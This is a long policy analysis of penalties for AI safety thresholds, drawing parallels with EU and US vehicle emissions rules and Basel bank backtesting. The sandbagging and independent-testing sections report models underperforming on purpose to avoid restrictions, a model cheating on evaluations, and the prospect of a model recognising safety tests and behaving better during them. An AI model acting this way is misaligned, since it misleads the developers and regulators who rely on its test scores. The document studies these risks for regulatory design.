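A developer can hide a model's capability by not testing for it thoroughly. To find out what a model can do, testers have to give it good instructions, suitable tools and enough computing time, a process called elicitation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Raising the limit on tokens, the units of text the model processes, from 10 million to 100 million improved results by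 up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer could therefore stay below a threshold just by setting a low token limit, without falsifying anything.

Developers can also keep a score below the threshold through timing and selective reporting. A developer could test an early version and then train it further, or test the model before adding the tools that customers will use. It could also run several tests for the same danger and publish only the low scores. Company policies only partly rule out these practices. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the 12 published policies set capability thresholds and nine cover when or how often to test, but only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities.

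### Evidence of sandbagging

Penalties can deter a developer from deliberately running a weak test. But a model that underperforms without being told to may also deceive its developer, who then reports a false score in good faith.

There is some evidence that models can sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in 2024 that some leading models did so in experiments where a high score would have led to restrictions on them. These experiments don't show that sandbagging has distorted a real safety decision. The testing organisation METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5 unlikely to be strategically underperforming, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), although it also caught the model cheating many times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sandbagging by the company's own models as a possible route to catastrophe that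 its precautions would probably block.

There appears to be no public case in which a developer of advanced models deliberately weakened a capability test to stay below a threshold. The concern that one might do so rests on incentives and expert opinion. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below thresholds.

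Some companies have recently reported crossing their own thresholds. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model passed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's own tests led to the pause, which is the opposite of sandbagging. But these thresholds carried no fine, and a company that did sandbag would be unlikely to publish the evidence.

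### How companies act near their own lines

Companies have two main ways of dealing with scores close to a capability threshold. They can set an early-warning level below the threshold, so that a model gets closer attention before it becomes dangerous, or they can add the safeguards without waiting for proof that the model has crossed the threshold. Both work like guard bands, since doubt about the score counts against release.

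Anthropic has taken the precautionary approach to chemical and biological weapons, acting as though its models can already give significant help to people seeking them, according to a report on the investor site Webull. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It believed its arguments would probably still have supported the lower rating but chose the higher one because it was uncertain.

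Adding an early-warning threshold only shifts the dispute to a lower threshold. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July 2026 was low, but those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. The disagreement was apparently about whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version for METR, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

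No available method could reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic believed that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and it shared its doubts with METR, so the episode is not evidence of manipulation. But it shows how a threshold encourages selective reporting, because "less than two" and "about two" describe nearly the same result, but only the first puts the company below the threshold.

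A company that sets its own threshold can also change the threshold instead of manipulating the score. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic updated its thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Such changes may well be improvements, but they make it harder for outsiders to compare successive reports. Google DeepMind also sets its own levels, and it lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as not having reached those for AI research, according to the forecasting site FutureSearch.

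### A common set of thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for every company, though companies could set stricter ones. The thresholds companies use now are hard to compare. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause, and Anthropic's current policy has none. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Companies also often use private tests that outsiders can't check. Anterola and colleagues fear that a company with strict thresholds will face pressure to match the weakest thresholds.

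One proposal for cyberattacks uses a series of levels instead of a single threshold. A model reaches the lowest level when it completes the whole 32-step attack at least some of the time. Higher levels cover finding new software vulnerabilities unaided and breaking into well-defended systems from start to finish. Testers would have to fix the token budget, the software around the model and the number of attempts in advance, which would remove several easy ways to hold a score down.

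The number of attempts strongly affects whether a model records any success. A model with a 5% success rate has a 60% chance of failing all of ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all of 50. A developer that wanted to stay below the lowest step would therefore prefer a short test. To stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the method they specify, however, one success is enough to meet this requirement.

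The lowest step uses a yes-or-no rule because a line at, say, a 5% success rate would be easier to dispute. That choice matters less now, because in spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten. Decisions about current models therefore depend on the higher steps, which are harder to test. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number. No authority has the power to enforce a shared threshold, even where testers could already check one.

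### Independent testing

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to manipulate a score, and it can keep its test questions secret. But recent reviews of Anthropic's models show that a tester can still depend heavily on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

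METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had a narrower basis, since the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

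Sandbagging matters more if the risk is judged low because models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, since a hidden capability would undermine that whole argument. A good score on a safety test would offer little reassurance, because the same testing methods might miss the danger.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public could see less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the important redactions. A regulator with legal powers could see everything, but courts and rival companies might reasonably object to a fine based on evidence they couldn't examine.

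Outside testers can also run out of hard enough tests. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no earlier public model had, and METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Without harder tests, testers can show that a model has exceeded a threshold but not that it is safely below one.

Cotra (2026) makes a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that AI systems escape human control, and outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on the tests. If it has, an independent tester could run the procedure honestly and still get a misleading score. The objection is weaker for refusal rates, because regulators can at least write new questions and have people check the answers.

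### Penalties for misreporting

A regulator can also punish false reports separately, so that lying costs more than admitting a poor score. A developer one point short can then admit it and pay the normal penalty, or lie and pay that penalty plus a further fine if caught. If the regulator catches a quarter of such lies, deterring them requires a further fine of more than $300 million under the fixed fine of $100 million, but only more than $30 million under the rate of $10 million per point.

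California's $1 million maximum fine would be too low under either kind of penalty. If it were the only extra fine for lying, the regulator would have to catch 99% of lies to deter them under the fixed penalty and 91% under the graduated one. The EU's maximum fine, which also covers misleading information, is large enough to matter to big companies.

Penalties for lying don't apply to a developer that tells the truth about a weak test. The regulator can therefore ask for the token budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the results of every run, as well as the score. METR did something similar with GPT-5, when OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the measured capabilities could be misleading. A dishonest answer to such a list would be a false statement, which a regulator can punish. Similarly, US carmakers must report and average all valid tests, so a carmaker that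 reports only a lucky retest is concealing the other results.

Misreporting penalties are least useful against sandbagging by the model itself. A developer deceived by its own model has not lied, and a heavy fine for an honest mistake could discourage it from investigating. The regulator could instead require developers to check for sandbagging and penalise those that don't.

### Less weight on any single score

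If the penalty depends on several tests, a developer gains less from gaming one of them. Suppose the regulator averages four tests and charges $10 million for each point the average falls below the required score. Adding a false point to one test then saves the developer $2.5 million. If the regulator instead charged a fixed fine for any average below the required score, a developer whose average was one point short could avoid the fine only by adding four false points in total, such as four on one test or one on each.

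If a model must pass every test, as China's standard requires, a developer that is one point short on one test and comfortably above the threshold on the others can avoid the whole fine by falsifying a single point. Averaging the scores can weaken this incentive, but it can also hide a serious failure. A model that scores 99% on three tests and 83% on a fourth has an average of 95% and would pass, even if the fourth test covered biological weapons.

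The number of tests also matters less if a developer can game them all the same way. Secretly tightening the filters for the official tests would raise all four scores at once. Averaging therefore works best with different kinds of evidence, such as secret questions, attacks by outside experts and checks on the version that customers use.

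## Penalties in vehicle emissions rules

Vehicle regulators have used penalties that grow with the size of the violation for decades, so there is evidence of how carmakers and lawmakers respond to them. The European Union charges carmakers for each gram of carbon dioxide (CO2) above a target, and the United States used to charge them for each tenth of a mile per gallon below a fuel economy target. American rules for truck engines combine a fee that rises with emissions and an upper limit on those emissions. The EU's road test for nitrogen oxides uses a pass-fail threshold with an allowance for measurement error.

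### The EU charge of €95 per gram

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) sets an "excess emissions premium" of

excess emissions × €95 × number of new cars registered

The excess is how far the average emissions of a maker's new cars are above its target, in grams per kilometre. A maker that is two grams over on one million cars owes a premium of €190 million. The Commission calculates the excess to three decimal places, so even a hundredth of a gram costs this maker €950,000. Unlike the Gas Guzzler Tax, the premium doesn't rise in steps, so makers have no reason to aim for a particular cutoff.

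Between 2012 and 2018, the rate was lower for small excesses. The first gram cost €5 per car, the second €15, the third €25 and each further gram €95.

| Excess, on one million cars | 2012–2018 | Since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | €5m | €95m |
| 2 grams | €20m | €190m |
| 4 grams | €140m | €380m |

The low early rates protected makers from bad luck, since a fleet's average depends partly on which cars customers buy. But they also gave makers little reason to remove the last three grams. The top rate has been €95 since the EU adopted it in 2009, so inflation has reduced its real value.

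Makers can also avoid the premium by pooling, where the Commission treats several of them as one company. Suppose a second maker sells 500,000 cars that average four grams below its target. If it pools with the maker that is two grams over, the combined excess is zero and neither owes the €190 million. The second maker can charge for this, so every gram below its target is worth money. Pooling therefore rewards makers for doing better than the standard, which an ordinary graduated penalty does not. It would suit AI misuse badly, because attackers would use the less safe of two pooled models.

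Other provisions let makers lower their official average without lowering their test results. From 2025 to 2029, a maker can deduct up to six grams of CO2 per kilometre for approved technologies whose emissions reductions the standard test doesn't measure. For a maker above its target, six grams can reduce the penalty by €570 per car. The regulation requires an independent body to verify each claim.

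### Three years instead of one

In June 2025 the EU decided to compare each carmaker's average emissions for 2025 to 2027 with its average target for those years, instead of judging each year separately. A carmaker that sells a million cars a year might be six grams over its target in 2025, one gram over in 2026 and seven grams under in 2027. It would owe €665 million under annual accounting but nothing under the three-year average.

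Averaging has an advantage as a penalty design, because a gram saved in a good year counts as much as one saved in a bad year. But the EU adopted it after 2025 had begun, when some makers had already invested to meet that year's target. The transport research group ICCT expects makers to miss their 2025 targets and make up for it later, so the change effectively delays the target. The result is more combustion-engine cars, fewer electric ones and substantial extra emissions.

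Makers also have until the end of 2027 to form a pool for 2025 or 2026, so they can wait until they know most of their results before deciding whether they need a partner.

The EU is negotiating further changes. Existing law requires average emissions to fall from their 2021 level by 55% by 2030 and by 100% by 2035. The Council of the EU's *CO2 in cars* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal to reduce the 2035 cut to 90% and to average results again over 2030 to 2032. In November 2026, the European Parliament's environment committee voted 48 to 30 for a draft negotiating position with a still smaller cut of 87.5%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers scale back 2035 car CO2 reduction targets amid industry pressure* (2026).

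Lawmakers have eased the burden through the target, the accounting period and the credits without changing the €95 rate. Each of these can matter as much as the rate. An AI regulator that fixed a fine of $10 million per point could similarly weaken it by lowering the standard from 95% to 93%, or by averaging a model's score with its successor's.

### Who paid the US fines

The United States has set Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) standards since 1975. Each maker must reach a minimum average for its cars and another for its light trucks. Jacobsen (2012), in *Evaluating U.S. Fuel Economy Standards*, studied how makers responded when the standard for cars was 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg) and the fine was $50 per vehicle for each mpg below it. A maker two mpg short on a million cars would have owed $100 million.

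Before facing a fine, a manufacturer could offset a shortfall with credits from the previous three years or make it up during the next three.

Toyota and Honda beat the fuel economy standard every year without trying to. BMW and Mercedes missed it every year from 1987 and paid about $500 million in fines. For these sellers of expensive cars, the fine worked as a price they could pay to keep missing the standard. Between 1990 and 2001, BMW's cars averaged 2.5 mpg below the standard and Mercedes's cars 3.3 mpg below, so at $50 per mpg the fines came to about $125 and $165 per car.

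Ford, General Motors (GM) and Chrysler behaved differently. Their averages over those years were almost exactly at the standard, never more than 0.2 mpg above it. Jacobsen estimated what one more mpg would have cost them per vehicle between 1997 and 2001:

| Maker | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | $52 | $251 |
| Chrysler | $373 | $157 |
| GM | $438 | $264 |

All of these costs exceed the $50 fine, so all three makers would have saved money by letting their averages fall and paying the fine. GM instead bore a cost of almost nine times the fine for its cars.

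Jacobsen's explanation is that a company that broke the standard faced legal risk, damage to its image and lost political goodwill as well as the fine, and that these extra harms did not depend on how far it missed the standard. Foreign makers of luxury cars had less to lose in these ways. If that is right, the total penalty for American makers jumped as soon as they missed the standard and then rose gently the further they missed it, even though the law imposed only the gradual fine.

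The estimates are indirect, however, because Jacobsen could not see the makers' costs and inferred them from markups. A maker struggling to meet the standard should charge more than demand alone would justify for its inefficient models, and less for its efficient ones. The figure for Ford's cars is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Jacobsen also reports that Soren Anderson and James Sallee, using a different method, put the cost at less than $20 per car. They studied a cheap loophole for cars that can run on ethanol. Makers had not fully used it, and they surely would have if the standard had been a heavy burden.

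Fuel prices may explain much of the gap. Petrol cost $1.45 a gallon in Jacobsen's data, and buyers wanted big cars. When Jacobsen reran the model with petrol at $3.50, the cost of complying fell to zero for Ford's cars and GM's trucks and by more than half for the rest. If complying cost $20, a $50 fine would be enough to explain why carmakers complied, even without any stigma.

The American companies eventually stopped complying. According to Just Auto, GM paid $128.2 million in penalties for the 2016 and 2017 model years. Stellantis, which now owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for 2019 and 2020, after paying about $400 million for earlier years.

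Jacobsen also simulated raising the standard by one mpg. Ford, GM and Chrysler each improved their fuel economy by the full amount, and GM's profits fell by 21% in the first year. Foreign makers' cars became slightly less efficient, because buyers who wanted large, powerful cars turned to companies that were either well above the standard or willing to pay the fine. Those companies' profits rose by 2% to 3%. An AI developer that made its model refuse more requests in order to meet a standard could lose customers to rivals in the same way, including those that had decided to pay the fine.

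The simulation also quantifies Polinsky and Shavell's point that standards do not limit how much people engage in an activity. Saving a gallon of petrol through the stricter standard cost society $1.97, compared with $0.59 through a petrol tax, which also makes people drive less.

### How the US rate went to zero

Harvard Law School's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Penalties* (2025) describes how the Obama administration tried to raise a fine that had barely changed for decades. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which runs the programme, raised it from $5.50 to $14 for each tenth of an mpg. Carmakers objected that they had already planned their next models, and NHTSA postponed the increase to the 2019 model year.

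The first Trump administration then tried to stop the increase in the fine. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that NHTSA could not delay the increase indefinitely. NHTSA returned the fine to $5.50 in 2019, but the same court overturned that decision in 2020 because federal law required the agency to adjust the fine for inflation. In January 2021 NHTSA delayed the increase until the 2022 model year, and in April 2022, under President Biden, it restored the original date.

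A carmaker planning its 2019 cars therefore had to wait until 2022 to learn which penalty rate applied. If a million of its cars averaged two mpg below the standard, it would owe $110 million at the lower rate or $280 million at the higher one, even with no error in measuring fuel economy.

Congress ended the dispute with Section 40006 of the July 2025 budget law, which set the maximum penalty at $0.00 and left the rest of the statute in place, according to Sidley's *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*. Carmakers must still meet the standards but face no fine if they don't. NHTSA then told them that they would owe no fines for model years 2022 and later, according to InsideEVs' *The Feds Just Let Carmakers Off The Hook*.

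In September 2026, NHTSA then signed *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2026), which resets the standards themselves for model years 2022 to 2031. CBS News' *Trump administration rolls back Biden-era fuel economy standards* (2026) reports that regulators expect an average of 34.9 mpg by 2031, compared with an earlier projection of 50.4. The lower standard will make it hard to learn whether stigma alone can get manufacturers to comply, since many would probably meet it anyway.

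### Is a ban harder to undo?

The American record gives little support to the idea that a ban is more durable than a rate because repealing a ban is more visible than changing a number in a budget law. California had planned to phase out new petrol cars by 2035. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025) describes the plan as in effect a complete ban, with similar effects in 17 states that followed California. In June 2025, President Trump signed a resolution to end the plan, a month before the fuel economy fines went to zero.

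The European case is less clear, because the EU's 2035 target amounts to a ban without formally being one. Once the target is zero, a petrol car that emits 120 grams per kilometre will add €11,400 to the penalty its maker owes, and few buyers would pay that much extra. Lawmakers are now loosening that target too, nine years before it applies.

But neither ban had taken effect. A ban that has been in force for years gains defenders, because companies that adapted to it would lose their advantage if it were repealed. A graduated penalty can gain defenders in the same way if companies earn money from beating the standard. Tesla earned $2.8 billion worldwide from selling regulatory credits, according to Just Auto, although this did not keep the American fines in place.

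Who can change a penalty seems to matter more than whether it is graduated or set at a threshold. NHTSA spent years trying to hold its penalty rate down, but courts blocked it twice because a statute required the increase. Congress then lowered the rate in one vote. Writing an AI penalty into law and indexing it to inflation would make it hard for a hostile regulator to cut the rate, but not for a hostile legislature.

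### Fees for truck engines that miss the standard

American law treats heavy-duty engines differently. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can let a manufacturer sell engines that miss a new emissions standard if it pays a fee on each one, called a nonconformance penalty. Congress created the fee in 1977 so that a strict new standard would not drive a company with lagging technology out of business. An engine whose emissions exceed a set upper limit cannot get a certificate, even if the manufacturer offers to pay.

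The EPA bases the fee on what compliance costs. If S is the standard, U the upper limit and e the engine's emissions, the fee before annual adjustments is

r₁ × (e − S), for emissions up to a point X

C₅₀ + r₂ × (e − X), for emissions between X and U

C₅₀ is the average cost of making an engine comply, and X is the point where the first line reaches C₅₀. The second rate, r₂, is set so that the fee at the upper limit equals C₉₀, the 90th-percentile cost of compliance.

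Suppose the standard is 0.20 grams per horsepower-hour and the limit is 0.50. The average cost of compliance is $3,000, the 90th percentile is $4,500 and r₁ is $20,000 per gram. A manufacturer then owes $1,000 for an engine at 0.25, $3,000 for one at 0.35 and $4,500 for one at 0.50, and it cannot sell one at 0.51.

The Act requires the fee to rise over time and to remove any competitive disadvantage to companies that comply. The fee is meant to take away whatever a company saves by falling behind. Kaplow and Shavell instead recommend a fee equal to the harm, which lets a company with high compliance costs pay indefinitely. Basing the fee on savings has some appeal for AI, because nobody can say how much harm a point on a refusal test prevents, but rival developers know roughly what the point cost them.

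It also requires the regulator to find out those costs, which can be contentious, as it was with the engine maker Navistar. Most manufacturers met the 2010 limit of 0.20 grams for nitrogen oxides by treating the exhaust with a urea solution. Navistar tried to do without this equipment and covered its excess emissions with credits from earlier years. When the credits began to run out, the EPA issued an emergency rule in January 2012 that let Navistar keep selling engines that emitted up to 0.50 grams, for a fee of at most $1,919 per engine.

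Rivals that had paid for the new equipment sued. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in June 2012 (*Mack Trucks v. EPA*) because the EPA had skipped the usual public consultation without good reason. That September the agency issued a final rule with a maximum of $3,775, almost twice the earlier maximum. The court struck down that rule too in December 2013 (*Daimler Trucks North America v. EPA*), again over consultation. By then Navistar had switched to the urea system.

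The courts never decided what the right fee was, but the first figure was about half of what the EPA settled on eight months later, and competitors had challenged it as too low. Companies that have paid to comply have the motive and the technical knowledge to challenge a low rate. An AI regulator would benefit from hearing from compliant developers before setting a fee based on compliance costs, but it should remember that they gain from exaggerating those costs.

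### An allowance for error in Europe's road test

The EU's Euro 6 rules limit nitrogen oxides from diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. This is a threshold rule, because a model that fails can't go on sale. Regulators originally tested only in the laboratory, and many diesels that passed emitted several times the limit on the road. In 2017 the EU added a road test, in which portable equipment measures the exhaust during ordinary driving.

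Portable equipment is less accurate than laboratory equipment, so the Commission multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor", a guard band that favors the company.

| Applied to new models from | To all new cars from | Factor | Diesel limit on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | September 2019 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | January 2021 | 1.5, soon cut to 1.43 | 120, then 114 mg/km |
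| September 2023 | September 2024 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Measurement error accounted for only part of the first factor. The Commission put the measuring equipment's margin of error at 0.5, and the other 0.6 gave carmakers time to redesign their vehicles.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in court. In December 2018 the EU's General Court agreed that the Commission had in effect raised the limit, which only Parliament and the Council could do, but it left the factors in force for the time being. Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned the judgment without ruling on whether the factors were lawful. It held that the rule did not affect the cities directly enough for them to sue.

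Better equipment and better evidence about its errors brought the factor down from 1.5 to 1.1, which removed most of the allowance without changing the limit. An AI regulator could treat grading error the same way, by publishing a margin and shrinking it as graders improve. The 2.1 factor shows the risk of mixing an allowance for error with a concession. If a regulator accepts 90% on a test with a standard of 95%, developers and the public should be able to see how many of the five points are for error and how many are a concession.

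### What makers did about the CO2 target

The EU premium gave carmakers the same reward for every gram they cut from the official emissions figure, whether or not emissions on the road also fell. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Mathias Reynaert (2021) analysed European car sales from 1998 to 2011 and found that official emissions fell by 14%. Makers achieved this through new technology and by gaming the test, and hardly any of it came from selling smaller cars or changing relative prices. Reynaert concluded that the standard missed its emissions target and did not improve overall welfare, and he blamed a political process that led to weak design and enforcement.

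Reynaert's data end just before the first premiums in 2012, so they show what carmakers did before the charge but not how they behaved once they had to pay it.

*From Laboratory to Road*, a series of reports by Uwe Tietge and colleagues, used fuel records from several countries to compare cars' CO2 emissions on the road with their official laboratory figures. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and about 39% above it for those sold in 2017. If a fleet's official average fell 30% over that period, from 170 to 119 grams, its real average would have fallen only about 10%, from about 184 to 165 grams.

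Much of this was legal, because the old test allowed makers to prepare a car in ways that no driver would, for example by fitting harder tyres and leaving out heavy optional equipment. Europe's penalty rose smoothly with emissions, so makers did not rush to reach one particular score, but the regulator still based the penalty on test results that did not reflect emissions on the road.

The Volkswagen scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which were subject to a threshold rule, although it is often told as part of the same story. Volkswagen had fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only during it. Researchers at West Virginia University drove two of the company's models with portable equipment and measured road emissions of up to 35 times the American limit. The EPA made the case public in September 2015, and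 fines, settlements and repairs have cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

Both kinds of penalty therefore failed when the test was weak. The threshold led one company to fake an entire pass, while the graduated premium coincided with a slow drift across the whole industry, much of it within the rules. The drift may be harder to punish, because no manufacturer had to lie. The closest parallel in AI is a model that recognises a safety test and refuses more carefully during the test. This could happen even if no one at the developer intended it.

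The EU has since improved the measurement. It has based makers' CO2 averages on a more realistic laboratory test since 2021, and new cars carry meters that record the fuel they burn. The Commission's first results from these meters, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about a fifth more CO2 than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figure, largely because owners charge them far less often than was assumed in the test.

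National authorities must also test cars already in use and check for software that artificially improves results, and the Commission must account for any deviations when calculating a maker's average. The Commission has until 31 December 2026 to publish a method for using road data to adjust each maker's average from 2030. A maker whose cars did well only in the laboratory would then pay for the difference. The equivalent for a language model would be to charge the developer based on a sample of the model's answers in actual use, with the official test as a first estimate.

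## Penalties in bank capital rules

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its shareholders, so it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders do. Regulators require a minimum because shareholders keep the profits from risky bets, while depositors, deposit insurers and taxpayers may bear much of the loss if the bank fails.

Bank capital rules set minimum capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, which count a risky loan more heavily than a safe government bond. The minimum for common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is mostly shares and retained profits, is 4.5%. It is set by the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards countries write into their own law. Supervisors have attached penalties to numbers like this one for three decades, and some of those numbers are very noisy.

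### A noisy test of banks' risk models

Large banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital their trading needs. A model that understates the risk lets the bank hold less capital, so in 1996 the Basel Committee added a check called backtesting. Its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) describes the method. Each day the model produces a loss figure, called value-at-risk, that the bank's actual loss should exceed on only 1% of trading days. The supervisor counts the days over the past year, or about 250 trading days, on which the loss was larger. Each of these days is called an *exception*.

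An accurate model has 2.5 exceptions a year on average. The bank's capital requirement equals a measure of its trading risk times a multiplier that rises with the number of exceptions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now | Increase in requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
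| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The current multipliers come from the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, which calls the middle zone amber. They are lower than the earlier ones because they apply to a newer risk measure that generally gives larger figures, but the percentage increases have hardly changed.

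In the red zone, the supervisor presumes that the model is faulty, imposes the highest multiplier and may stop the bank from using the model. The yellow zone was originally more flexible. The Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", so a bank could avoid a higher multiplier by showing that its model was sound. Sudden market turmoil might be a good excuse, but leaving an overseas office's positions out of the model would not be.

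### Why one line was not enough

The Committee considered a single pass mark but rejected it because no number of exceptions reliably separates good models from bad ones. Its figures show the trade-off between failing good models and passing bad ones. In these figures, coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within the model's estimate, so an accurate model has 99% coverage.

| Model fails at | 99% model fails | 98% model passes | 97% model passes | 95% model passes |
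|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 exceptions | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

If the line is set at seven exceptions, a model with 97% coverage passes 37.5% of the time. Moving the line to five cuts that to 12.8%, but then more than one in ten accurate models fail. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss figure from a model with 99% coverage is nearly 25% larger than from one with 97% coverage.

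The three zones match penalties to the strength of the evidence, so the results most likely to be bad luck bring the smallest penalties. They don't make the test more accurate. The yellow zone starts at five exceptions because an accurate model has five or fewer 95.88% of the time. The red zone starts at ten, a count that an accurate model almost never reaches.

These probabilities hold only if each day is independent, which is least true in a crisis, when one shock can cause a string of exceptions at every bank. The Committee allowed for this in rare cases. The EU went further in 2020 and let supervisors ignore pandemic-era exceptions that did not come from faults in the model.

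### How the Committee sized the steps

The Committee tried to make each increase just large enough to bring a faulty model back to 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. Under a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.13 times the loss exceeded on 2% of days. Multiplying the original factor of 3 by 1.13 gives about 3.40.

The same calculation reproduces every other step in the 1996 schedule to within 0.03. For example, seven exceptions suggest 97.2% coverage, which requires a multiplier of 3.65. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* notes that real trading results often have "fat tails", meaning more extreme losses than a normal distribution predicts, and that these may require larger increases. It says this concern influenced the steps, but the steps are barely larger than a normal distribution implies.

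A penalty sized this way resembles the fee for truck engines that miss an emissions standard, since both take back what the company saved. The bank penalty doesn't take back quite all of it, because a faulty model sometimes passes. The following figures assume that trading results are normal, days are independent and the supervisor applies the schedule mechanically. A bank whose model has 98% coverage reports about 12% less risk than it should. It stays in the green zone 44% of the time, and penalties raise its requirement by 11% on average. Bad luck also raises the requirement for a bank with an accurate model, by about 1.7% on average. The bank that understates its risk therefore holds nearly 4% less capital than if it had reported honestly.

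A bank saves more capital when its model is much worse. With 95% coverage, it reports 29% less risk and needs about 9% less capital, because the multiplier stops rising at ten exceptions. The schedule alone therefore doesn't deter a bank that wants to greatly understate its risk, and deterrence depends on the supervisor's power to stop the bank from using its model.

The newer rules use that power more often, because they also test each trading desk separately. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital with a standard formula, which usually requires more. The penalty is sudden, but a desk with an accurate model almost never has 13 exceptions, and even one with 97% coverage has that many only about 4% of the time.

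Another desk test compares the model's daily profits and losses with those from a full revaluation of the desk's positions. One of its two measures is the correlation between them. A desk whose correlation falls below 0.70 enters the red zone and can no longer use its model until the correlation rises above 0.80. This gap keeps a desk that hovers around 0.70 from repeatedly losing and regaining its model, as an AI developer near a single threshold might repeatedly move in and out of a sanction.

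### Did banks overstate their risk?

A bank can avoid exceptions by reporting more risk than it has, and many banks did so before the 2008 financial crisis. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. Accurate models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, found the same pattern at five large US banks, whose average loss figures before the crisis were roughly twice what 99% coverage required.

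Fear of the backtest is a poor explanation for an error that large, because doubling a loss estimate doubles a bank's capital requirement, while the worst backtest result raises the requirement by only a third. Part of the explanation is that banks' daily results included fees and commissions, which the risk models left out, so steady fee income hid some trading losses. The rules now exclude fees. They also require banks to count exceptions twice, once with actual results and once with the results they would have had without that day's trading, and to use the larger count.

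Banks whose models were cautious before the crisis still had too many exceptions during it. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported that UBS had 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007, its first since 1998. An accurate model would have produced about 22 over those nine years. At all five American banks, exceptions were too frequent during the crisis and came in clusters. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute this largely to the banks' models taking months to reflect the rise in market volatility. A simple statistical model that was updated with each day's results still had too many exceptions, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and they did not cluster.

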